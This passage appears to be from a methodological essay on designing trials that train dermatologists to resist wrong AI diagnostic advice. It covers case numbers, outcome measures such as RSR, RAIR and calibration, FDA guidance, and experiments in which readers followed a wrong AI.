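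More readers do not make up for a narrow choice of cases. If the 12 cases with wrong advice are all melanomas that the AI missed, the trial provides little evidence about false alarms. The FDA recommends confidence intervals that account for differences between cases as well as between readers.

### The price of more wrong advice

CORA was wrong in one of every eight decisions. To include 12 wrong answers at that rate, a test would need 96 cases with advice. With only 60, the model would have to be wrong on one case in five, and readers might notice how often it was wrong and start to distrust it. Their distrust would raise RSR in all three groups, leaving less room for training to improve it, and would probably lower RAIR.

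Withholding feedback during the test should limit this problem. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, which gave no feedback, students' willingness to accept the AI's answers did not change systematically over the first four questions, even when the AI was wrong every time. Dermatologists are better at recognising bad advice about skin, so they may become warier even without feedback. Researchers can check for this by comparing how often readers switch in the first and second halves of the test.

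A study could also recruit more readers and show each of them fewer wrong answers. With 54 readers per group, six wrong answers in 48 cases would be enough, and that matches CORA's error rate.

The FDA advises against adding cases to a study based on how the device performs on them. Its guidance concerns studies that measure how much a device helps, and adding cases the device gets wrong would distort that result. A training trial can add such cases because it compares groups that all see the same mistakes, but clinicians' average accuracy in the trial would not be a fair estimate of their accuracy with the model in practice.

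### Which results should count?

RSR can't be the only main outcome, because a course that taught readers to ignore the model would also raise it. Suppose each reader sees 60 cases with advice, 12 of them with wrong advice, and is right at first on six of those 12. Raising RSR from 65% to 80% would preserve 0.9 more correct answers per reader (15% of six). If readers are wrong at first as often as the CORA physicians were, each will also have about 13 chances to accept a correction. A fall in RAIR of only 7 points would lose 0.9 of those corrections, which would cancel the gain.

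A trial with 34 readers per group would probably miss such a fall. With a starting RAIR of 64% and the same correlation of 0.1, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 13 points. Researchers would need about 125 readers per group to rule out a fall of 7 points. The smaller trial can therefore show that training helps readers resist wrong advice, but not that it helps them overall. In a clinic where the model makes fewer mistakes, even a smaller fall in RAIR could cancel the benefit.

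If the training aims to improve confidence, calibration error is a better main outcome. Readers would rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100% before and after seeing the advice. The first rating shows how well they know their own ability, and the second also reflects what they think of the model. The FDA suggests finer rating scales, such as 7-point and 100-point scales, but for measuring discrimination, not calibration. Researchers should also report resolution, as in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*.

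For patients, the most important errors are missed cancers and needless referrals or biopsies. The FDA recommends calculating sensitivity and specificity from an explicit decision, such as whether to recall the patient, rather than deriving them from a rating afterwards. In its example, readers decide first and then give a rating that fits the decision. Researchers running a dermatology trial could ask clinicians "Would you biopsy or refer?" in the same way, and count missed cancers separately from needless referrals or biopsies.

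Referral behaviour can change even when the overall referral rate does not. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment asked for a second opinion on about 1% of findings, whether they saw the AI's output from the start or only after giving their own answer. But when they disagreed with the AI, those who had seen its output from the start asked for a second opinion more often. A training trial should therefore report referrals separately for cases where the reader and the AI disagree.

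Trust questionnaires are easier to collect than any of these measures, but people's ratings of an AI can differ from what they do with its advice. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students rated from 1 to 7 how often the AI had been wrong. The average rating was 3.0 for an AI that had been right on the first four questions and 4.0 for one that had been wrong on all four, so the students had noticed some difference. Yet on the fifth question, 90% of the first group and 89% of the second switched from their own answer to the AI's.

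Students often followed a bad AI even when they clearly recognised that it was bad. In the first experiment, where students got feedback, they gave the AI that was always wrong an average score of 5.6 out of 7 for how often it made mistakes, although most had accepted its answer on the fifth question. A questionnaire can help explain readers' behaviour, but if a trial measured only trust, a course could look successful even if readers went on accepting the same wrong diagnoses.
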